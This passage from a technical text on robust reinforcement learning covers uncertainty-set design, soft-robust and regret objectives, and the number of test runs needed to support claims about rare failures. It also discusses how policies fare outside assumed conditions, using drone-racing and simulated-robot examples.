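When several transition probabilities depend on the same cause, separate sets also allow combinations that could never occur. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each set of transition probabilities as a mixture of a few shared distributions, called factors. The mixing weights are fixed, and the adversary can change only the factors. In their healthcare example, a doctor chooses a drug dose for a patient who moves between five states of health and may die. Genetics and demographics influence all these transitions. The factor-based set produced less pessimistic policies than a set rectangular by state. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) constructs factor-based sets from hospital data.

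Grand-Clément proves in his 2026 notes that if rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor-based set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The version of a factor that most lowers the average next value in one state also does so in every other state that uses the factor, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing separately for each state. The policies in the healthcare example were probably milder because the rectangular set used for comparison was larger than this smallest one. Having few factors to estimate may still justify a smaller set, but linking states through shared factors does not by itself reduce caution.

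If rewards depend on the next state, the link can matter, but computing the worst case is then NP-hard, even for a fixed policy and a single factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies sets in which only some states share factors. Grand-Clément shows that these sets too reduce to rectangular sets when rewards are independent of the next state, and suggests that using rectangular sets directly may be easier.

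### Limits on how fast conditions change

A simulator's settings also link its transitions. All of a pendulum's transitions, for example, depend on the same mass and rod length. But most robust deep reinforcement learning still lets the adversary choose new settings at every step. Zouitine and colleagues limit the change in settings at each step to L, which suits gradual changes such as a rod wearing or traffic building up.

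For example, suppose friction can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8 and a robot acts 50 times a second. With L = 0.001, friction takes at least 8 seconds to cross the range. With L = 0 it stays constant for the whole run, and with L = 0.4 the limit has no effect.

The current settings become part of the state, and the adversary chooses only the next small change. If the agent can observe the settings, value iteration converges as usual. In practice it often can't, so Zouitine and colleagues also train agents that see the previous state and action, from which they may partly infer the settings, and agents that see only the current state. Neither type of agent has the convergence guarantee.

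They report that their methods outperform earlier robust deep learning methods when conditions change gradually, and remain robust on standard benchmarks. The first result is expected, because the agents were trained for gradual change. The designer still has to choose L, and a robot that drives onto a wet floor can experience a much larger change in one step.

### Averages over the set

In 2018, Derman and colleagues proposed a "soft-robust" objective that replaces the minimum over the uncertainty set with a weighted average. In the two-action example, weighting the estimates and the upper limits equally produces failure rates of 0.085 for A and 0.025 for B. The means are 57.5 for A and 56 for B, so A is slightly better. This agrees with the 55 percent threshold, since the bad case has a weight of only 50 percent.

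The soft-robust method, as Mankowitz and colleagues define it, averages the transition probabilities at each step, so it is ordinary planning with a more pessimistic nominal model. It can give inaccurate values when a condition stays fixed for a whole run. If the machine's failure rate is either 0.01 or 0.03 with equal probability, its expected value is (50.3 + 25.2)/2 = 37.7, but planning with the average rate of 0.02 gives 33.6. Drawing the model once per run would be more accurate, but according to Grand-Clément, finding the best policy for that problem is generally intractable even with two possible models.

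Mankowitz and colleagues found that soft-robust agents beat ordinary ones on eight of their nine control tasks, but that the soft-robust agents did not beat the fully robust ones and performed worse as the disturbances grew. In the two tasks they examined more closely, both the soft-robust and the fully robust agents remained competitive in the unaltered simulator, so full protection reduced performance only slightly there and left little excess caution for the softer method to remove.

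*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses several nested uncertainty sets, each with its own confidence level, to strike a balance between the average and the worst case. Suppose the designer is 60 percent sure that A's failure rate is at most 0.07 and B's at most 0.02, and certain that they are at most 0.12 and 0.04. The highest average failure rates consistent with this are 0.09 and 0.028, which give A a mean of 55 and B 55.5. The choice now depends on both sets instead of the wide one alone.

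### Regret in place of return

A policy's regret under a given model is the best return possible under that model minus the policy's own return. *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2013) proposes minimizing regret instead of maximizing the worst-case return.

If the estimates in the two-action example are the lower ends of the ranges, B's largest regret is 75 − 53.6 = 21.4, which occurs when A rarely fails and B often does. A's largest regret is 58.4 − 40 = 18.4, which occurs in the opposite case. Minimizing the largest regret therefore selects A, although maximizing the worst-case mean selects B. Regret counts missed gains as well as losses, so it penalizes a cautious policy when the danger turns out to be small.

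This makes the choice depend on actions that nobody would take. Suppose a third action returned 70 when A often fails and B rarely does, but 0 in the opposite case. A's largest regret would rise to 30 and B's would stay at 21.4, so B would be chosen instead. The third action itself would not be chosen, because its largest regret is 75. Regret is also a poor guide when a loss threatens survival, because a disaster adds little regret if every available action would have led to one.

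### Measured trade-offs

Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the best policies for every weight λ between 0 and 1 in

maximize [ λ × nominal return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return ].

When only the rewards are uncertain, a single linear-programming procedure finds the whole trade-off curve. Because the return is linear in the rewards, lowering the weight λ has the same effect as shrinking the uncertainty set. For example, λ = 0.5 gives the same policy as full worst-case planning with every reward range half as wide. Since the planner can mix policies, each additional unit of protection reduces nominal return by at least as much as the one before.

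Their example is a machine that costs more to run as it deteriorates and that the operator can replace at a known price. Expressed as negative returns, the two ends of the curve are:

| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the estimates | −16.79 | −29.28 |
| Best for the worst case | −18.76 | −25.68 |

Full protection worsens the result by 1.97 in the nominal case and improves it by 3.60 in the worst case. If only these two cases were possible, full protection would be justified on average only if the worst case had a probability of at least 35 percent. In simulations where the estimates were correct on average, policies close to the nominal one had the best mean results, while more cautious policies did better on measures that gave extra weight to high costs.

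If transition probabilities are uncertain, the best compromise between nominal and worst-case performance can require the agent to remember how it reached its current state. In Xu and Mannor's example, one state offers a safe payoff of 5 or a gamble worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. With equal weights on the two cases, the gamble scores 6, so it is the better choice if the agent arrived by a normal route. But the agent can also arrive by a route that is possible only if the nominal model is wrong. Only the worst case matters then, so the safe 5 is better than the gamble's 4. A designer can still approximate the tradeoff curve by solving the robust problem for several uncertainty set sizes and evaluating each policy under both the nominal and the worst model.

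Protection had only small drawbacks in two experiments from 2026. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most cautious training lowered a small language model's near-average scores slightly or not at all. In Chaudhary and colleagues' simulated rocket landing, protection increased propellant use by 0.6 percent. Both experiments compare only a few settings, so they do not show the level at which extra protection stops being worthwhile.

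### When caution is worth its price

Calculations can overstate how much expected performance is lost through protection, because they assume that the nominal model is right, and because optimizers favour actions that the model overrates. If the cart completes ten trial trips without a breakdown, its estimated breakdown rate is zero, and going slow on the first leg appears to worsen the expected result by 4. If the true rate is 0.1, going slow worsens it by only 2.1.

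Caution can also compensate for a deliberately simplified model. Planners sometimes merge similar states to make a problem smaller, and the merged model does not distinguish between them. *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian, 2014) treats this loss of detail as model uncertainty and plans for the worst case. Its bound on the lost return is smaller than the usual one by a factor of 1/(1 − discount), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, though the actual loss may not shrink by that much.

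In this section, the benefit and the drawback of protection are both differences in mean return, which is the wrong comparison when one failure does lasting harm. B returns 16.6 less than A per run on average, but 194 more in the worst tenth of runs. A firm that could not survive a loss of 400 might accept the lower average even if it were certain of its estimates.

For a decision that repeats many times, the break-even failure rate shows whether the data justify caution. With five failures in 100 trials of A, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.10. That is above the break-even rate of 0.083, so B remains a reasonable choice. With 15 failures in 300 trials, the limit is about 0.076, and the case for choosing B based on average return is weak unless conditions in use differ from those in the trials.

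The designer should also examine the worst-case model that the solver finds. If the robot is heavy and on ice in one step but light and on rubber in the next, the uncertainty set needs a limit on how fast conditions can change. If all 50 parts fail at three times their estimated rates, the designer could add a budget that limits the total error across parts, assuming the errors are independent. That budget is safe only if no shared fault, such as a bad sensor, could have biased every estimate.

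## Testing the finished policy inside and outside the assumed uncertainty

A solver calculates a policy's worst-case return or failure probability from a model. The designer can check that calculation mostly by running the finished policy enough times and counting the results. Conditions outside the model are harder to test because the designer first has to think of them.

### How many runs a tail claim needs

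If a policy fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so n clean runs rule out failure rates above 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. A test that allows one failure takes about 4,700 runs, and one that allows two takes about 6,300. The designer has to fix the number of runs and permitted failures in advance, because extending the test after every failure until it passes raises the chance of approving a policy that exceeds the limit above 5 percent.

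Good policies often fail such a test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, completes 3,000 runs without a failure only 22 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a policy needs a true failure rate of at most about 0.007 percent.

If enough policies are tested, a bad one can pass by chance. If 20 candidates all fail in 0.1 percent of runs, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one completes 3,000 clean runs. The designer should therefore choose a policy on one set of runs and test it on another. Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, tuned their training settings on one group of altered simulated robots and tested the resulting agents on eight further tasks. They also warn against choosing by the score in adversarial training, because a high score may only mean that the opponent was weak.

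A CVaR estimate needs even more care, because the 1 percent CVaR from 1,000 runs rests on just 10 of them. Suppose a run normally returns 100, but a crash returns −1,000 and happens in 0.1 percent of runs. The true CVaR at 1 percent is −10. A test of 1,000 runs gives these estimates:

| Crashes in the test | How often this happens | Estimated CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 | 37% | −10 |
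| 2 | 18% | −120 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −230 or lower |

After a test without crashes, the designer can say with 95 percent confidence that the crash rate is below 0.3 percent. If no run can return less than −1,000, the CVaR is then at least −230, a bound far below the estimate of 100.

### Searching for rare failures

Importance sampling, which sped up training for CVaR, also reduces the number of runs needed for testing. Suppose a drone meets a strong gust in one run out of 1,000 and crashes in half of those runs, so its failure rate is 0.05 percent. If testers put a strong gust into half of 1,000 runs, the drone crashes about 250 times. Each crash counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, so the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.05 percent, with a standard error of about 0.003 percent. Ordinary simulation would need about 670,000 runs for the same precision.

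The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of gusts. If strong gusts are five times as common as assumed, the drone crashes five times as often as estimated. The method can also miss failures that it does not target. Suppose a software fault also crashes the drone in 0.1 percent of calm runs, which raises the true failure rate to 0.15 percent. There is a 61 percent chance that the test's 500 calm runs include no such crash, in which case the estimate is still about 0.05 percent, with the same small standard error. Another 3,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly include a crash and reveal the error.

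An adversarial search looks for any permitted conditions that make the policy fail, however unlikely they are. Suppose a robot falls only when six independent settings are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. Random draws produce that combination once in a million runs on average. A program that changes the settings a little at a time and keeps the changes that lower the return may find it far sooner, if the robot gets steadily less stable as the settings approach that combination. If the robot walks perfectly until it falls, the return stays the same until then and can't guide the search.

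One failure inside the uncertainty set disproves the claim that the policy is safe throughout the set, but does not show how often failures will occur. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, as Vinitsky and colleagues showed in tests with swapped adversaries. A designer should therefore freeze the finished policy and train new adversaries against it from several random starting points.

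### When the true value lies outside the range

A robust policy's worst-case return is a lower bound only for models in the uncertainty set. Guarantees for domain randomization have a similar limit. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compare a policy trained on the average over a set of simulators with the best possible policy for the real world. They assume that the real world matches one of the simulators and that the policy has memory. For a set of M simulators, a short argument shows why the match matters:

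1. Suppose some learning program, without knowing which simulator it faces, earns at most G less than the best policy for that simulator, whichever one it is.
2. The randomized policy has the best average return over all M simulators, so its average shortfall is also at most G.
3. No shortfall can be negative, so the shortfall in any one simulator is at most M × G.

Step 3 covers the real world only if it is among the M simulators. In that case, Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps, so the average shortfall per step shrinks in long runs. Their proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable time, which rules out tasks where a mistake is permanent.

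When the true value lies outside the assumed range, the estimate from the logs falls at or beyond the edge of that range. Suppose the designer guarded against breakdown rates up to 0.2 and the cart breaks down on 30 of 100 fast legs. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.21 to 0.40, so the assumed range is too narrow. Six breakdowns in 20 legs would give the same estimate, but the interval would run from 0.12 to 0.54, so the true rate could still be within the assumed range.

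The obvious fix is to widen the range. Mankowitz and colleagues did this for their pendulum by raising the longest training length from 1.2 metres to 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0. They report that returns rose as the longest training length approached the test lengths of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. The 2.0-metre version no longer tests extrapolation, because its range includes the test lengths. They also changed the nominal model, which had been the smallest alteration in each set. The ordinary agent did better when its nominal model was closer to the test conditions, though the robust agent still at least matched it. Some of the original gap between the agents was therefore due to the nominal model on which the ordinary agent had trained.

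Test conditions can also fall outside the assumed set when every individual value is within its range. Vinitsky and colleagues trained their agents with random settings only on robots whose friction was scaled equally across the body. The final tests were outside that set because they mixed high and low friction on one body. The table shows the average return with equal scaling and how much it fell with mixed friction.

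| Training | Hopper, same friction | Fall with mixed friction | Ant, same friction | Fall with mixed friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1,182 | 60% | 6,336 | 54% |
| One adversary | 1,094 | 17% | 6,349 | 50% |
| Three adversaries | 2,039 | 22% | 6,432 | 49% |
| Random settings | 2,662 | 39% | 6,743 | 46% |

On HalfCheetah, returns changed by no more than about 5 percent. On Hopper, agents trained against one adversary lost the smallest share of their return, partly because it was low to begin with. Agents trained on random settings lost 39 percent but still had the highest return under mixed friction, so a designer should look at the return itself as well as the percentage lost.

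### When conditions change after the data were collected

A confidence level for an uncertainty set applies to the system as it was when the designer collected the data. If a motor later wears or a battery drains, the set can stop containing the true model. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the policy has not changed.

Natraj and colleagues studied a simulated vehicle that moves 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent more slowly than planned. They recorded a separate set of errors for each slowdown, and the resulting margins met their guarantees. A margin based on the 5 percent slowdown would be too small for a vehicle that had since worn down to a 20 percent slowdown. After a planned straight run of 15 metres, the first vehicle would be 0.75 metres short and the second 3 metres short. On a curve, the slow vehicle also leaves its planned path, because it turns at the same rate while covering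 less ground.

Change-point detection, one of the methods Dietterich recommended for detecting faulty models, compares the latest k observations with the k before them. Suppose a machine's failure rate rises from 0.01 to 0.03 per step. With k = 100, the earlier 100 steps would contain one failure on average and the latest 100 would contain three, a difference that chance often produces. With k = 1,000, the expected counts are 10 and 30, a difference large enough to be clear evidence of a change, but by then the machine has had about 20 more failures than it would have had at the old rate.

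A policy can respond sooner if it estimates the changing quantity as it acts. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) does this for a racing drone. During training, a network learns to infer quantities available directly only in the simulator, such as the drone's position, its motors' top speed and the camera's angle, which can shift when the drone hits a gate. In flight, the network infers these using only measurements of rotation and motor speed and a rough image of where the gates are. The policy ignores the drone's accelerometer because its readings hit their limit in hard manoeuvres.

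In training, the drone's top motor speed ranged from 2,480 to 3,720 radians per second. In one real flight with a draining battery, it fell to 2,200, about 11 percent below the bottom of that range. Verraest and colleagues report that the drone estimated the loss of power accurately and adjusted its path. This is encouraging evidence for online estimation, even slightly outside the training range, but a single flight without failure is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95 percent.

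### When errors share a cause

The same drone completed 75 laps in 15 flights without a crash. If the laps were independent, this would put the crash rate below about 4 percent per lap. But laps in the same flight share a battery and a camera angle. If these conditions decide whether a flight succeeds, there are only 15 independent trials, and the upper limit is 18 percent per flight.

The loss of evidence can be much larger. Suppose a designer collects 3,000 runs without a failure, 150 on each of 20 days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + 149 × 0.1 = 15.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 190 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 1.6 percent.

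Shared causes also invalidate any guarantee that relies on multiplying failure probabilities or on errors cancelling out, such as the guarantee for the narrow uncertainty set for the machine with 50 parts. Failures with a shared cause usually cluster. If failures are independent and average one a day, the chance that a month includes a day with six or more is less than 2 percent. Such a day in the log suggests a shared cause, perhaps a wet floor or a bad sensor.

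Testing on more days, robots and sites adds more evidence than repeating tests under the same conditions. If the designer can identify a shared cause of error, such as a wet floor, the model should include it so that it affects every step of a run. Otherwise, the uncertainty set should allow all the estimates to be wrong in the same direction.

### When the model leaves something out

If a model omits a relevant variable or outcome, no guarantee calculated from that model can be trusted, because neither CVaR nor a worst-case search accounts for the omission.

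In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe a racing drone, Swift, and state many of the things their model omits. Swift raced three human champions around a 75-metre course with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. The team trained its policy in simulation. The most important discrepancies between simulation and reality were that real drones move differently from simulated ones and that Swift's estimate of its own position is noisy. To model both, the team flew an early policy on the real course while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. They then added the measured errors to the simulator and continued training, but these measurements were specific to that drone and course.

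Swift's training did not cover some other conditions. Swift never trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and fly on if the drone still works. Its vision system relies on the course looking as it did in training, so a change in lighting can make it fail. The policy also has no information about its opponent. Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower. It therefore lost 32 percent of its races through collisions (95 percent interval 15 to 54 percent), which is acceptable in a sport but would not be in a delivery service.

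Kaufmann and colleagues note that Swift flies for the fastest expected time even when it is ahead and a slower lap would win. Changing the objective to CVaR would not let Swift slow down when ahead, because Swift's state does not include who is ahead.

If the model omits a possible outcome, that outcome appears in the logs as a transition to which the model assigns zero probability, and a single reliable record of it disproves the model. An omitted variable leaves a pattern that the recorded state does not explain. If gate detection fails in 1 percent of frames at noon and 8 percent at dusk, the model probably needs to include light. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the vision system under more varied conditions.

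When the designer cannot list what the model omits, an alarm can hand control to a cautious fallback policy, but false alarms limit its usefulness. Dietterich reports a test in which a detector trained only on the letters A and B had to flag all other letters. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

Suppose the cart had an alarm of that quality and went slow on both legs whenever it sounded. A false alarm would lower the mean return by 5.1, and a correct alarm would raise it by 4.5 if the breakdown rate had risen to 0.5. Compared with always going fast, using the alarm raises the mean return only if the breakdown rate is high in more than 37 percent of runs. The case for the alarm is stronger if the fallback prevents something much worse than a lost delivery.

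Dietterich's example of a portfolio of methods is SATzilla, a program that chooses among solvers for logic problems. It solved 92 percent of a benchmark, while the best single solver in his comparison solved 80 percent. Part of its advantage is that a logic program can check a solution before reporting it. A drone usually can't test a manoeuvre in advance, so it has to rely on a less certain alarm to trigger its fallback.

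### Whether protection carries over to unmodelled errors

Researchers disagree about how much protecting against modelled errors also helps with unmodelled ones. Dietterich's slogan that acting conservatively confers robustness suggests that it helps, but he also lists separate remedies for what the model omits.

Some of the best evidence that robust training can help outside the assumed uncertainty comes from Hopper, a simulated robot. Vinitsky and colleagues' adversaries could alter only the robot's motor commands, yet training against three of them more than tripled the return under mixed friction and nearly matched the return from training on varied friction. The cautious grid policy also coped with shifted obstacles, and the simulated Mars flights withstood large disturbances that training had not included.

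Other results on the same robots suggest that training with adversaries does not always help. Training with a single adversary lowered Hopper's return by 7 percent when mass and friction changed uniformly, and on Ant even several adversaries helped little under mixed friction. NR-MDP also scored poorly in Zouitine and colleagues' benchmark. Swift's success gives only weak support for general caution, because it depended on measuring the errors and adding them to the simulator.

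Vinitsky and colleagues point out, as a partial explanation, that an adversary acting through the motors cannot imitate every change in mass or friction. They suspect that the original RARL experiments went better because Pinto and colleagues applied forces to carefully selected leg joints. On this view, training against modelled dangers also protects against unmodelled ones when both require the same kind of safety margin. A path that stays clear of walls helps against slipping, a gust or a misplaced obstacle, but not when a camera cannot recognize a gate at dusk.

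A designer can test this for a particular system by leaving one known disturbance out of training. For example, a robot might train with varied mass and friction and then be tested with a delay in its motors. If the protected policy does no better than an ordinary one, the designer has little reason to expect it to help against unknown disturbances. A good result is weaker evidence, because the designer can only hold out a disturbance that somebody has already thought of.
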